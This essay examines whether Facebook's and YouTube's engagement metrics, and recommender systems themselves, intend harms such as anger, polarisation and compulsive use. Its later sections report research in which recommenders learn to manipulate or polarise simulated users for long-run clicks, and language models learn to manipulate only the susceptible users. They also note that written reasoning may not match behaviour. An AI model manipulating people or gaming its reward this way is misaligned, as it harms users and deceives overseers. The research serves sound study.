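The new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would then write, so comments were partly a means to more posts.

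A like earned one point, while an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. An RSVP to an event earned 15 according to Metz, and 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment between strangers was therefore worth 9 points.

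A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Both "You are a complete idiot" and "I am sorry for your loss" would qualify. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the research behind the scale seemed quite limited, because its authors didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. So Facebook chose to count long comments, but it doesn't seem to have chosen hostile ones specifically.

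The change succeeded on its own terms. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a November 2019 research note that lists time in the News Feed among the things that rose during 2018.

### What the staff knew

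In 2017, before the launch, a Facebook staff member objected to giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes the staff member's worry about a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". A colleague replied that this was possible.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in changing the algorithm because his business depended on it, but that November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher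 warned that some publishers would take advantage of this pattern.

In an internal Facebook report of April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of Facebook's change to its ranking algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. They said they tried not to use them, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". These parties were describing their own conduct, and it suited them to blame Facebook. But if their accounts are true, the people who wrote the posts intended these quarrels in the plainest sense.

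*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the weight of the angry reaction over the same period. The table lists that weight alongside what staff had reported by then.

| Year | Angry reaction, in likes | What staff had reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Controversial posts might gain |
| 2018 | 5, then 4 | Links with more negative comments get more clicks |
| 2019 | 4 | Angry reactions are "much more frequent" on toxic posts and misinformation |
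| 2020 | 4, then 1.5, then 0 | Users dislike getting angry reactions to their posts |

Outsiders could see some of this too. Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2017 report that hyper-political publishers were especially good at provoking anger and a 2019 report that the angry reaction dominated many pages. These correlations show that anger and bad content went together, which would be true to some extent under any weights, but not how much the weights contributed.

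The leaked documents also need careful reading. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of an integrity team, which worked on content quality, says that Facebook's internal "posting culture" makes the leaks easy to misread. One example is "Is Ranking Good?", a May 2018 presentation described in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Its author argued that ranking makes weak friendships easy to keep and so discourages personal sharing, which MSI was supposed to revive. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. A memo like this shows that someone at Facebook held a view, but more evidence is needed to show that the people who set the weights shared it.

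### The proposed remedies

In July 2019 staff circulated a proposal to cut the weight of several reactions, including the angry one, to that of a like or to zero. Managers rejected a worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later wrote, "The voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Someone revived the idea later that year, but the weights again stayed the same.

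By then, Facebook's ranking rules conflicted. In April 2019 it had introduced a way to demote posts that drew disproportionately many angry reactions, while its main formula still gave each of those reactions four points. Demotion also didn't always work. The average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist found in 2019 that a few scored as much as a billion. A demotion that halved such a score left it at 500 million, easily enough to put the post at the top of the feed.

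According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook finally cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. (Metz describes an internal announcement that put the date at around 1 October.) The company's data scientists found that users then got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", and were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus don't give the sizes of these effects, and Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, making "love" and "sad" worth two likes each and no longer counting single-character comments.

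It isn't surprising that activity held up, because users clicked the angry reaction only 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied about 2.1 billion points a week, less than 2% of the total from those three buttons. They could matter a great deal to a particular political post while having very little effect on the company's overall numbers.

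Another remedy was to weaken "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that lifted a post if Facebook's models predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, this reduced false content about health and civic matters, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. The integrity team wanted to extend it more widely. One practical reason, according to an undated internal Facebook document, was that the software that recognised civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk.

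Anna Stepanov, who led the team, briefed Zuckerberg and reported his answer in an April 2020 memo. He was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Its other changes after 2018 included showing civic posts less often in feeds and no longer recommending civic and political groups, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

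Facebook disputed much of the criticism. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing since decades before Facebook existed. Another spokesperson told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because Facebook already took likes, comments and shares into account, and that the company had run three tests before the launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the integrity team existed to find and reduce the damage.

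### What Facebook was aiming at

The history of the angry reaction is weak evidence that Facebook wanted anger. The company had raised the weights of all five new reactions together, as it usually did with features it wanted people to adopt. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the newspaper coverage for playing this down, and proposed a headline about "unintended consequences". Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry face to show that they disliked something, although this would get them more of the same. He may have been careless or joking, but the remark would be odd from someone using the button to spread anger. When managers kept the weight in 2019, the recorded reason was that they did not want to treat one emotion as worth less than another.

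Techdirt's word "unintended" is too generous for the later years. By the end of 2019, the people who considered the proposal had been told what kinds of post attracted the reaction. Even the motives for fixing it were mixed, since in July 2020 the team asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

Downstream MSI is a stronger case for the designers' view. Facebook had test results, not just correlations, and Zuckerberg's condition shows what he was unwilling to give up. If much of the MSI at stake came from reshares of false and divisive posts, he was keeping those posts in the feed for the MSI they generated, and on the counterfactual test they were a means. If most of it came from harmless posts that the change would also have pushed down, the false ones were a by-product he accepted. The published accounts don't include that breakdown.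 If Stepanov's memo is accurate, Zuckerberg knew in either case what downstream MSI did, at least for health and civic posts, so oblique intention is a reasonable description of his decision.

In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing its number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and recommended video instead. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". The word "tactic" implies that, at least for that team, meaningful interactions were a means of bringing people back rather than something it wanted for its own sake.

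### YouTube's second and third thoughts

YouTube has publicly changed its metric more than once. Its recommendations were originally designed to increase views. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* says this rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, and mentions thumbnails of cleavage. In 2012 the company started to favour videos that people kept watching, and it later reported that views immediately fell by 20%.

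YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks to watch time is about as close as real life comes to a counterfactual test of a company's aims. YouTube found that clicks no longer tracked what it wanted them for and accepted a large loss of them, so it evidently hadn't wanted clicks as an end. But the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because YouTube also wrote in its 2012 post about how much it had to grow to become the most important medium in more people's lives. When it extended the change to search, it described the experimental results as positive because there was "less clicking, more watching". This judged the new metric by whether that metric rose, a test that usually gives a favorable result.

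Watch time also had side effects. The 2021 post gives the example of staying up late to watch random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube says it surveyed viewers to find out which minutes they valued, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. It calls the result "valued watchtime". YouTube's *Recommendations* still lists satisfaction surveys among the system's inputs. Todd Beaupré of YouTube, quoted in Search Engine Journal, says the aim is to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do.

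YouTube uses the surveys alongside watch time, so it still benefits when somebody regrets a late night but keeps watching. In 2019 it also changed its recommendations to reduce "borderline" content. By YouTube's own figures, Americans then spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. If those figures are right, YouTube could greatly reduce a side effect without giving up its metric, and after that it could hardly claim to have no power over what remained.

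### Keeping a metric after learning what it does

Suppose a gardener discovers in March that her sprinkler has been flooding her neighbour's cellar since February. She didn't flood it intentionally in February, and learning about it later doesn't change that. If she now leaves the sprinkler on to water her lawn, she floods the cellar knowingly. She directly intends the flooding only if it helps her get something she wants, such as a lower price on a house she hopes to buy.

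Much the same reasoning applies to keeping a metric. Facebook's 2019 findings can't show that it intended angrier politics in January 2018, when it had one employee's suspicion and a colleague's "It's possible". Launching then was perhaps reckless, if the risk was unreasonable and the people who approved the launch had heard of it. As the findings accumulated, Facebook moved from possible recklessness towards knowledge, even though it hadn't changed the feed. But knowing about the effects isn't enough for direct intention, which would require them to be part of Facebook's reason for keeping the weights.

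For most of the thousands of settings in a large feed, leaving a setting alone isn't a decision. But staff had proposed specific changes to these weights and their managers had rejected them, so from then on keeping the weights was a choice.

The speed of Facebook's responses is also imperfect evidence of what it intended. When MSI reduced daily users in India, Facebook adjusted it within about five months, but the company did not stop rewarding anger until 2020. The difference probably reflects its priorities, but a fall in daily users also appears on a dashboard at once, whereas researchers did not establish the link between angry reactions and misinformation until 2019.

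The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a case that makes direct intention harder to prove. A host wants to give a party for fun but wouldn't do it if she had to clean up alone. She expects her guests to feel indebted and help. Kamm argues that the host gives the party partly because her guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Similarly, managers might want a ranking that gets friends talking, know that it reduces viewing time, and adopt it only because the comments from quarrels will make up for the loss. Those quarrels can count as a means under the counterfactual test, but on Kamm's view the managers rely on them without aiming to cause them.

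Kamm's distinction seems sound for the party, where the host doesn't make sure that everyone feels indebted. It is less convincing for a feed that a company retunes every few months, because managers who keep checking that the quarrels still make up for the loss, and would adjust the weights if they didn't, are treating the quarrels as something to maintain.

### The chairman and the environment

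Most people who judge these companies have never heard of double effect. Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested how ordinary people use the word "intentionally". He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company's board. Half read that a vice president tells the chairman a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The other half read the same story, except that the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about helping it.

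Of those who read the story about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the story about help said he had helped it intentionally. His attitude and the certainty of the side effect were the same in both stories. In a second experiment, about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether his order moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire, the figures were 77% and 30%.

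The result is unusually robust. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the chairman experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project, with thousands of participants in many countries, and found a difference at least as big as Knobe's. Other researchers have found the same pattern in Hindi speakers and in four- and five-year-olds. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) found a similar effect in a survey of professional judges in France, who were more likely to call a side effect intentional if it was more severe.

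Researchers still dispute why this happens. Knobe concluded that moral judgement is part of how we apply the concept of intention, so we call a side effect intentional partly because we judge it bad. Adams and Steadman replied that participants want to blame the chairman and know that "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. If they are right, the experiment measures what people are willing to imply, and people's concept of intention could be as morally neutral as philosophers had assumed.

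Edouard Machery argued that morality isn't needed to explain these judgments. In his story, a man orders the largest smoothie in the shop. If he hears that it comes in a commemorative cup, which he doesn't care about, 45% of people say he got the cup intentionally. If he hears instead that the price has gone up by a dollar, which he also doesn't care about, 95% say he paid the extra dollar intentionally. Machery thinks people regard the dollar, like the harm to the environment, as a cost accepted for a benefit. This fits Zuckerberg's "tradeoff". But accepting a cost isn't the only thing that matters, since Ron Mallon's later experiments found the moral asymmetry even where the character wouldn't have regarded the bad side effect as a cost.

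Hugh McCann (2005) found that people are much less willing to say that the chairman *intended* to harm the environment than that he harmed it *intentionally*. So a critic who says Facebook intentionally made politics angrier and a spokesman who says it never intended to might both be using the words normally. The experiments don't show which usage a court should follow. They suggest that the public won't accept indifference as a defence, at least when an executive has heard the warning and said he doesn't care.

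### Outrage at algorithms

The chairman makes the decision himself, whereas a feed puts software between the executive and the result. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, Bigman and colleagues (2023) report eight studies on how this changes people's reactions. Participants, who included tech workers as well as members of the public, read about hiring decisions that discriminated against women, made by either a person or an algorithm.

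Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when employees did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers attributed the difference to perceived motive, because participants were less likely to think an algorithm was prejudiced. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

In this respect the participants reasoned sensibly, since prejudice is part of what makes a bigoted manager so objectionable and hiring software presumably has none. But that doesn't mean the company deserves less blame. Somebody chose the software and decided what to measure, and may have kept it after seeing whom it rejected. Participants who looked for a motive in the algorithm and found none seem to have given too little thought to the people who made these decisions.

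Hiring differs greatly from ranking posts, and nobody in these studies had received repeated internal warnings. Still, the findings suggest that people may judge a feed differently depending on whom the description mentions. Backstrom described an optimisation that others exploit, and an account like his would probably provoke less anger than one about managers who rejected a fix, even though both describe the same weights.

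## Whether a ranking system plans or only predicts

When Facebook's managers kept their ranking weights, they could think ahead to the comments they would lose by changing them. The claim that a ranking system has intentions of its own depends on whether it, too, ever acts for the sake of a later result. A model that only predicts which post a user will comment on next, and puts that post first, does not seem to do this. It might still change the user over the months, just as a café that always serves people their last order might change their diet.

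A system plans in a weak sense if it chooses an item because of what that item leads to later. It plans in a strong sense if it also works out the later steps, as a chess program does when it tries out moves and replies before choosing. Most of the evidence about recommenders concerns the weak sense.

### One session or two

Suppose a feed can open a user's session with item A or item B. Item A keeps her watching for 5 minutes and doesn't change her habits, so her next session also lasts 5 minutes. Item B keeps her watching for only 4 minutes but starts a habit, so her next session lasts 8 minutes.

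| Item | This session | Next session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| A, if the habit formed anyway | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| B, if the habit formed anyway | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A system that maximises time in the current session shows A, which gets 5 minutes to B's 4. A system that maximises total time over both sessions shows B, which gets 12 minutes to A's 10. If the habit would form whichever item she saw, the two-session system would show A instead, because A would get 13 minutes to B's 12. The habit is therefore that system's reason for showing B, so the system intends the habit under Ward and colleagues' counterfactual definition.

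Systems can also fall between the one-session and two-session cases. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers usually set a discount factor, γ, which determines how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. In this example A is worth 5 + 5γ and B is worth 4 + 8γ, so B wins when γ is above one third. An engineer who raised γ from 0.3 to 0.4, perhaps only because training went better that way, would have given the system an incentive to build habits in users.

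An ordinary prediction model could also choose B. If its engineers trained it to predict minutes over two sessions instead of one, it would give B a 12 and A a 10 and rank B first. The model would not need to represent a habit. If the habit later began to form anyway, the model would keep showing B until somebody retrained it on new data. In this case, the model and the company's routine of retraining it respond to the habit together.

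The model could also be wrong that B builds a habit. If heavy users happen to like B, their next sessions will be long whatever they see, but the records will make B look valuable. An A/B test that measured users' next sessions could show whether B makes them longer. Without such a test, a model that has only identified heavy users can appear to be cultivating habits.

### Fitting people's behaviour and steering it

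Computer scientists call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. A traffic app that forecasts a jam, for example, may send drivers another way and so prevent it. Recommenders make performative predictions constantly, because their predictions affect which posts a user sees, and so which ones she can click on.

A performative prediction can be good in two ways. In an invented example, a feed predicts how likely a user is to click on a political post, and shows her more politics the higher its prediction. Seeing more politics makes her more interested in it, so her actual click rate is always 20% plus six tenths of the prediction. The feed's error is the average squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if she clicks and 0 if she doesn't.

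| Prediction | Click rate that results | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

If engineers keep retraining the feed on her latest behaviour, its prediction will rise from 20% to 32%, then to 39%, and gradually towards 50%. It stops rising there because a prediction of 50% produces a click rate of 50%. The prediction now matches the behaviour it causes, but its error is the largest in the table because she is equally likely to click or not.

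A system that took its own influence into account would predict 0% or 100%. Both predictions are wrong by 20 points, but they make her easier to predict, and the error falls to 0.20. If D(p) is the behaviour that results from using prediction p, the two aims are:

fitting: find a p that is the best prediction of D(p)

steering: find the p with the smallest error on D(p), compared with every other prediction on the behaviour that it would cause

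Fitting also changes people, as this user's growing interest in politics shows. But only steering chooses among possible changes by how much reward each would bring, so only steering counts as planning, even in the weak sense.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) draw a similar contrast in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger et al. don't regard such influence as bad in itself, since a good collision alarm prevents the collisions it predicts by changing what drivers do.

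### Short-sighted learners and the loop around them

Training a system only on immediate results seems to guard against steering. The system may then have an incentive to influence people without learning to act on it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they ran simulations to find out what makes a system start acting on it.

In one of these, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its past self or defect against it. This table gives the reward for each choice.

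| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

In any round, defecting gains half a point but costs a full point in the next round. A program that always defects therefore averages −0.5 points per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

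They then put a second learning process, population-based training, around the first. Many copies of a program learn side by side, and at intervals the outer process replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating. Each program still learned only from the current round, but the outer process kept those with high scores, and programs that had been cooperating tended to score higher.

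Another common method, Q-learning, learned to cooperate without an outer loop. In three of five runs it ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time, although it too was set to ignore the future. This seems to have happened because a program that repeats its choices mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, when rewards are better. Its records therefore paired cooperation with better rewards, which made cooperation look more profitable than it was. The error is like that of the feed that credits item B with the long sessions of heavy users, and it is hard to call it planning in any sense.

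The researchers also simulated a news site. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender's only task was to predict which article a user would click on. Over 20 trials, adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused extra change only above 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it benefits from this kind of influence.

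These are toy environments, and the researchers say they built the news site so that recommendations would change its users. Rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own past choices, was a remedy that worked in the simpler tests but did not work well on the news site.

The outer loop matters because every large platform has one, in its cycle of retraining, tuning and A/B tests. In their survey of manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that this cycle might favour long-run strategies that raise company profits, even if every model in it learns only from short-term results. For example, if the metrics for Instagram's automated search included return visits and its tests ran for long enough, the search would select weights that put item B first, even though the prediction model would still predict only one step ahead.

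That process is selection rather than planning, but the people who run it can plan, and they decide how long the test lasts and what counts as winning. Krueger and colleagues argue that a metric specifies only the ends, while the choice of learning method helps specify the means. Engineers who choose a method are therefore helping to decide the means, whether or not they think of it that way.

### Simulated users and long-run rewards

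A system trained on long-run rewards can influence people more directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. One of the five simulated users, the "strong left" user, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds.

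The researchers added one psychological effect. When a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 75%. They based this on studies of social media users who became more polarised after seeing much content from political opponents, though they stress that their version is a great simplification.

They trained the recommender by Q-learning, this time with future clicks included. For both left-wing users, it settled on a strategy with three phases:

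1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's clicks revealed which side she was on.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked on.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more than she would have at the start.

The recommender did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist user was a rough control, because opposing articles had no effect on him and the recommender gave him what he already liked. The recommender used the same three phases on partisan users who were not in its training.

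Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour "exploiting user tampering". By their definition, a recommender does it if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users later want. The second phase qualifies because there would be no point in spending a quarter of the session on articles a left-wing user ignores if her tastes were fixed.

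The test resembles the one for items A and B. There we supposed that the habit would form whatever the feed did, but under this definition we suppose that nothing the feed does can form it. A again scores higher, by 10 to 9, so both tests show that the habit is the reason for showing B.

The recommender therefore plans in the weak sense, since it gives up clicks now to get more later. Whether it plans in the strong sense depends on how Q-learning works. The program stores a number for each action in each situation, an estimate of all the reward still to come. After each step it nudges that number towards

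reward just received + γ × (highest estimate in the situation that follows)

Over many sessions, training adds the value of later clicks to the opposing articles that made those clicks more likely. The recommender then chooses the article with the highest learned value, without simulating what might follow. Its description of a situation includes only how many articles from each source the user has seen and how many she has clicked on, not her opinions.

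So it is fair to say that the recommender shows left-wing users right-wing articles in order to get clicks later. It is less clear that the recommender intends to polarise them, because it has no variable for opinion, although the researchers' model does. This difference matters to someone comparing the recommender with a human propagandist, but not to an outsider who wants to stop the behaviour.

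The researchers also compared the recommender with a simple strategy that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. The simple strategy scored about as well, yet every training run produced the tampering strategy. The comparison is imperfect, however, because some of the simple strategy's random choices would have polarised users by accident.

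### The preferences that users started with

Long-run training may raise engagement and still serve people badly by the standards they held earlier. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure this in another simulation. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, with most users starting near 130 degrees. Drawing on an economic theory of how people choose their preferences, they had users drift towards tastes that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. In some parts of the circle, users also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there.

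The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximize engagement over the whole session. They then scored the items users chose against both their tastes at the time and their original tastes. They also trained a third recommender for the long run, but its reward included how well its items suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random recommender.

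| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-run, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-run system got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had no value by their original preferences. The added terms reduced its engagement somewhat and largely prevented this change.

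The one-step system suggests that planning is not the whole problem. It also drew users towards one part of the circle, though much less strongly, and judged by their original tastes it did far worse than the system with the added terms. It had no incentive to change users' tastes, but those tastes changed as it gave people what they wanted at each step.

These results depend on an invented user psychology. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentives, and that real settings may differ. Users' original tastes are also a questionable standard, because someone who has spent a year learning to enjoy opera would score badly on it, and the researchers don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are. Together with the other simulations, the experiment shows that training can produce systems that influence people when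 ways to do so exist and are easy to find, but it doesn't show how easy they are to find among real users.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

The best evidence from real users comes from a campaign meant to reduce their use of an app. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. For a week from 29 April 2022, the platform slightly boosted the ranking of videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time for bed. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and ended for each user after one reminder.

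The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign week, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the second, and 2.18% more time overall. Among people who received a reminder because of the boost, the estimated increase in night use was 93%. In the eighth week after the campaign, the first group's night use was still 3.6% higher.

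Luo and colleagues think that the recommender learned from the campaign. On their account, it had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little evidence that they liked it. The reminders forced the system to show them more. Users responded, the system updated its estimates of their tastes, and the feed became more engaging.

If that is right, the system reversed the campaign's purpose without any planning. It only had to fit its predictions to new data about what people watched and rank accordingly, without foreseeing or preferring longer nights. The platform's public aim was to get people to bed, though internally it also welcomed the chance to experiment. The system would then have been working correctly when it produced the extra hours, even though neither the company nor the software was aiming at them.

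The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign increased use, but the researchers inferred the rest of their explanation and did not observe the recommender updating. Three findings support that explanation. The mix of videos in people's feeds changed and stayed changed. The types of video that celebrity fans had tended to receive before the experiment gained the most. The time people spent on live streams, which the boosted feed did not control, stayed the same.

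Other details fit less well. The share of celebrity entertainment in the feed rose by only 1.5% of its previous level during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, whereas gaming videos rose by almost 4% in both periods. This is strange if the system had mainly discovered a taste for celebrities. People who stay up late may watch more gaming videos at 3 a.m., in which case the feed followed their behaviour instead of causing it. The researchers also expected the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates point that way, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant. The researchers also can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform as a whole.

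They suggest that platforms could use similar campaigns to discover tastes that their recommenders have missed. A company that ran another sleep campaign for that purpose after reading these results could no longer call the extra viewing an accident.

### What platforms have deployed

Commercial recommenders have used reinforcement learning for years. Engineers at YouTube and at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, have published systems that use it, and one Kuaishou system is designed to bring users back to the app sooner. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues write that work by YouTube, Meta and others has significantly improved real-world performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans list Facebook among the platforms that had begun to adopt the method.

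Some real systems have long-run rewards, but to plan, they must also have learned to influence people for the sake of those rewards, and there is little public evidence that they have. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The simulated recommenders chose among three news sources or six mixes of content, in sessions of 10 or 30 steps. A real feed chooses among millions of items, and whether a user returns next month depends on her job, her friends and the weather as well as on what she watched. The effect of a single video may be far too small for the system to learn from.

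According to Carroll and colleagues, platforms first adopted long-term metrics partly to reduce clickbait, which attracts clicks but disappoints users. Item B could be a good documentary that holds her for only 4 minutes tonight but leads her to trust the app, or it could be the first episode of a series so long that she feels obliged to finish it. Both could produce the figures 4 and 8, and a system that receives only those figures would treat them alike. Rewarding return visits therefore creates an incentive for the feed to change people, whether or not they would be glad of the change.

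One-step systems deserve some suspicion too. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that angry posts and clickbait spread partly because recommenders learned to promote them for the immediate reaction. A feed could put post B, the quarrel, at the top without any plan, because the post gets its comments tonight. The main complaint in most public criticism of feeds could therefore be true of a system that only predicts. Planning becomes a serious possibility when the effects are slower, such as compulsive use or a gradual change in someone's politics. These effects are also the hardest to detect, and audits of live feeds are better at measuring what a feed promotes than why.

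Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a recommender that combines several models, each representing a different group, such as users, video makers or society at large. The model that represents the user's engagement would look only one step ahead, while the models for the other groups could use reinforcement learning. This would remove the direct incentive to influence the user now to get more clicks later. However, the tests with an outer loop suggest that the company's own cycle of testing and tuning might restore some of that incentive.

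### Reasons in writing

In 2025 and 2026, engineers increasingly built recommenders on language models, and some of these write out their reasoning before ranking items. This reasoning appears to be a plan that anyone can read, which other recommenders lack. If a recommender wrote about a user, "she will come back tomorrow if I leave the story unfinished," and then put the first half of a story at the top, it would be natural to say that it had planned her return.

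Ward and colleagues report a small example in which a model's written reasoning does match its behaviour. In a variant of the test in which GPT-4 had to get a user to say "banana", they told the model that the user would say it only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed "monkey" first, and hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. After the user mentioned a monkey, it wrote that the first step was complete and moved on to "banana". The researchers count "monkey" as an intended means. But their instructions supplied both the goal and the intermediate step, so the example shows a model following a plan more than devising one.

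A recommender's written reasoning can also differ from the process that produces its ranking. A language model learns to write the kind of text that its training rewarded. Such models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and Carroll and colleagues mention that this may be because the people who rated their answers approved of the tone. Similarly, if engineers reward a recommender for rankings that keep people watching and for explanations that sound considerate, it may learn to produce both, with little connection between them.

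Researchers can change the text to test whether it affects the ranking. If the ranking stays the same when they delete the sentence about the unfinished story, or replace it with one that recommends a complete story, the sentence played no part in the system's choice. If the ranking changes, the text was at least part of how the system reached its choice. To learn what the choice was for, they would still have to check whether the system leaves stories unfinished for users who will return tomorrow anyway.

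The lack of a written plan is equally weak evidence about whether a system plans. The Q-learning recommender could not produce text, but it followed its three phases reliably enough for researchers to plot them on a graph.

How a system treats different people may be more informative than what it writes. In 2024, Marcus Williams and co-authors reported training language models to win approval from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate users, and when only a small minority were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. These were chatbots rather than feeds, and the users were simulated, but the selectivity shows that a model was responding to whether manipulation worked. If it had flattered everyone, it might only have picked up a habit of speech.

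## What opacity does to each view

Researchers could test the simulated recommenders for plans because they had built the users and could change them. They can't change real users in the same way, few outsiders can experiment on a live feed, and even the feed's engineers can't trace exactly how a large model ranked items for one person. This opacity seems to excuse the designers, since people can't intend what they can't foresee. The objective is still visible, but it is harder to show that it explains a particular result. People are also tempted to treat an opaque system as an agent, even though they can't see most of the evidence that would show whether it is one.

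### A trading program that learned to retweet

A lawyer's thought experiment shows how opacity could remove the designers' intention. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) imagines a designer who gives a neural network share prices, news feeds and a Twitter account, and tells it only to make a profit. Within months it does. It places many orders and quickly withdraws some of them, and it has learned to retweet news stories before and after it trades, though the designer can't tell what the retweets are for. Then one share's price collapses within seconds, the program profits, and investors sue the designer for market manipulation. He answers that he never designed it to place phantom orders and was surprised that it retweeted anything.

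Bathaee thinks this defence would usually work. In his view, programs have no intentions, so a court must look for the intention of whoever made or used them. With older software, a court could find evidence of it in the instructions. In *United States v. Coscia*, a criminal case about "spoofing" (placing orders one plans to cancel, in order to move the price), the programmer testified that the trader had wanted programs that acted "like a decoy". A network that has learned from past prices contains no such instruction. If the test is whether the creator intended the effect, Bathaee writes, "there will almost never be any liability". Failing to forbid the conduct would probably be negligence.

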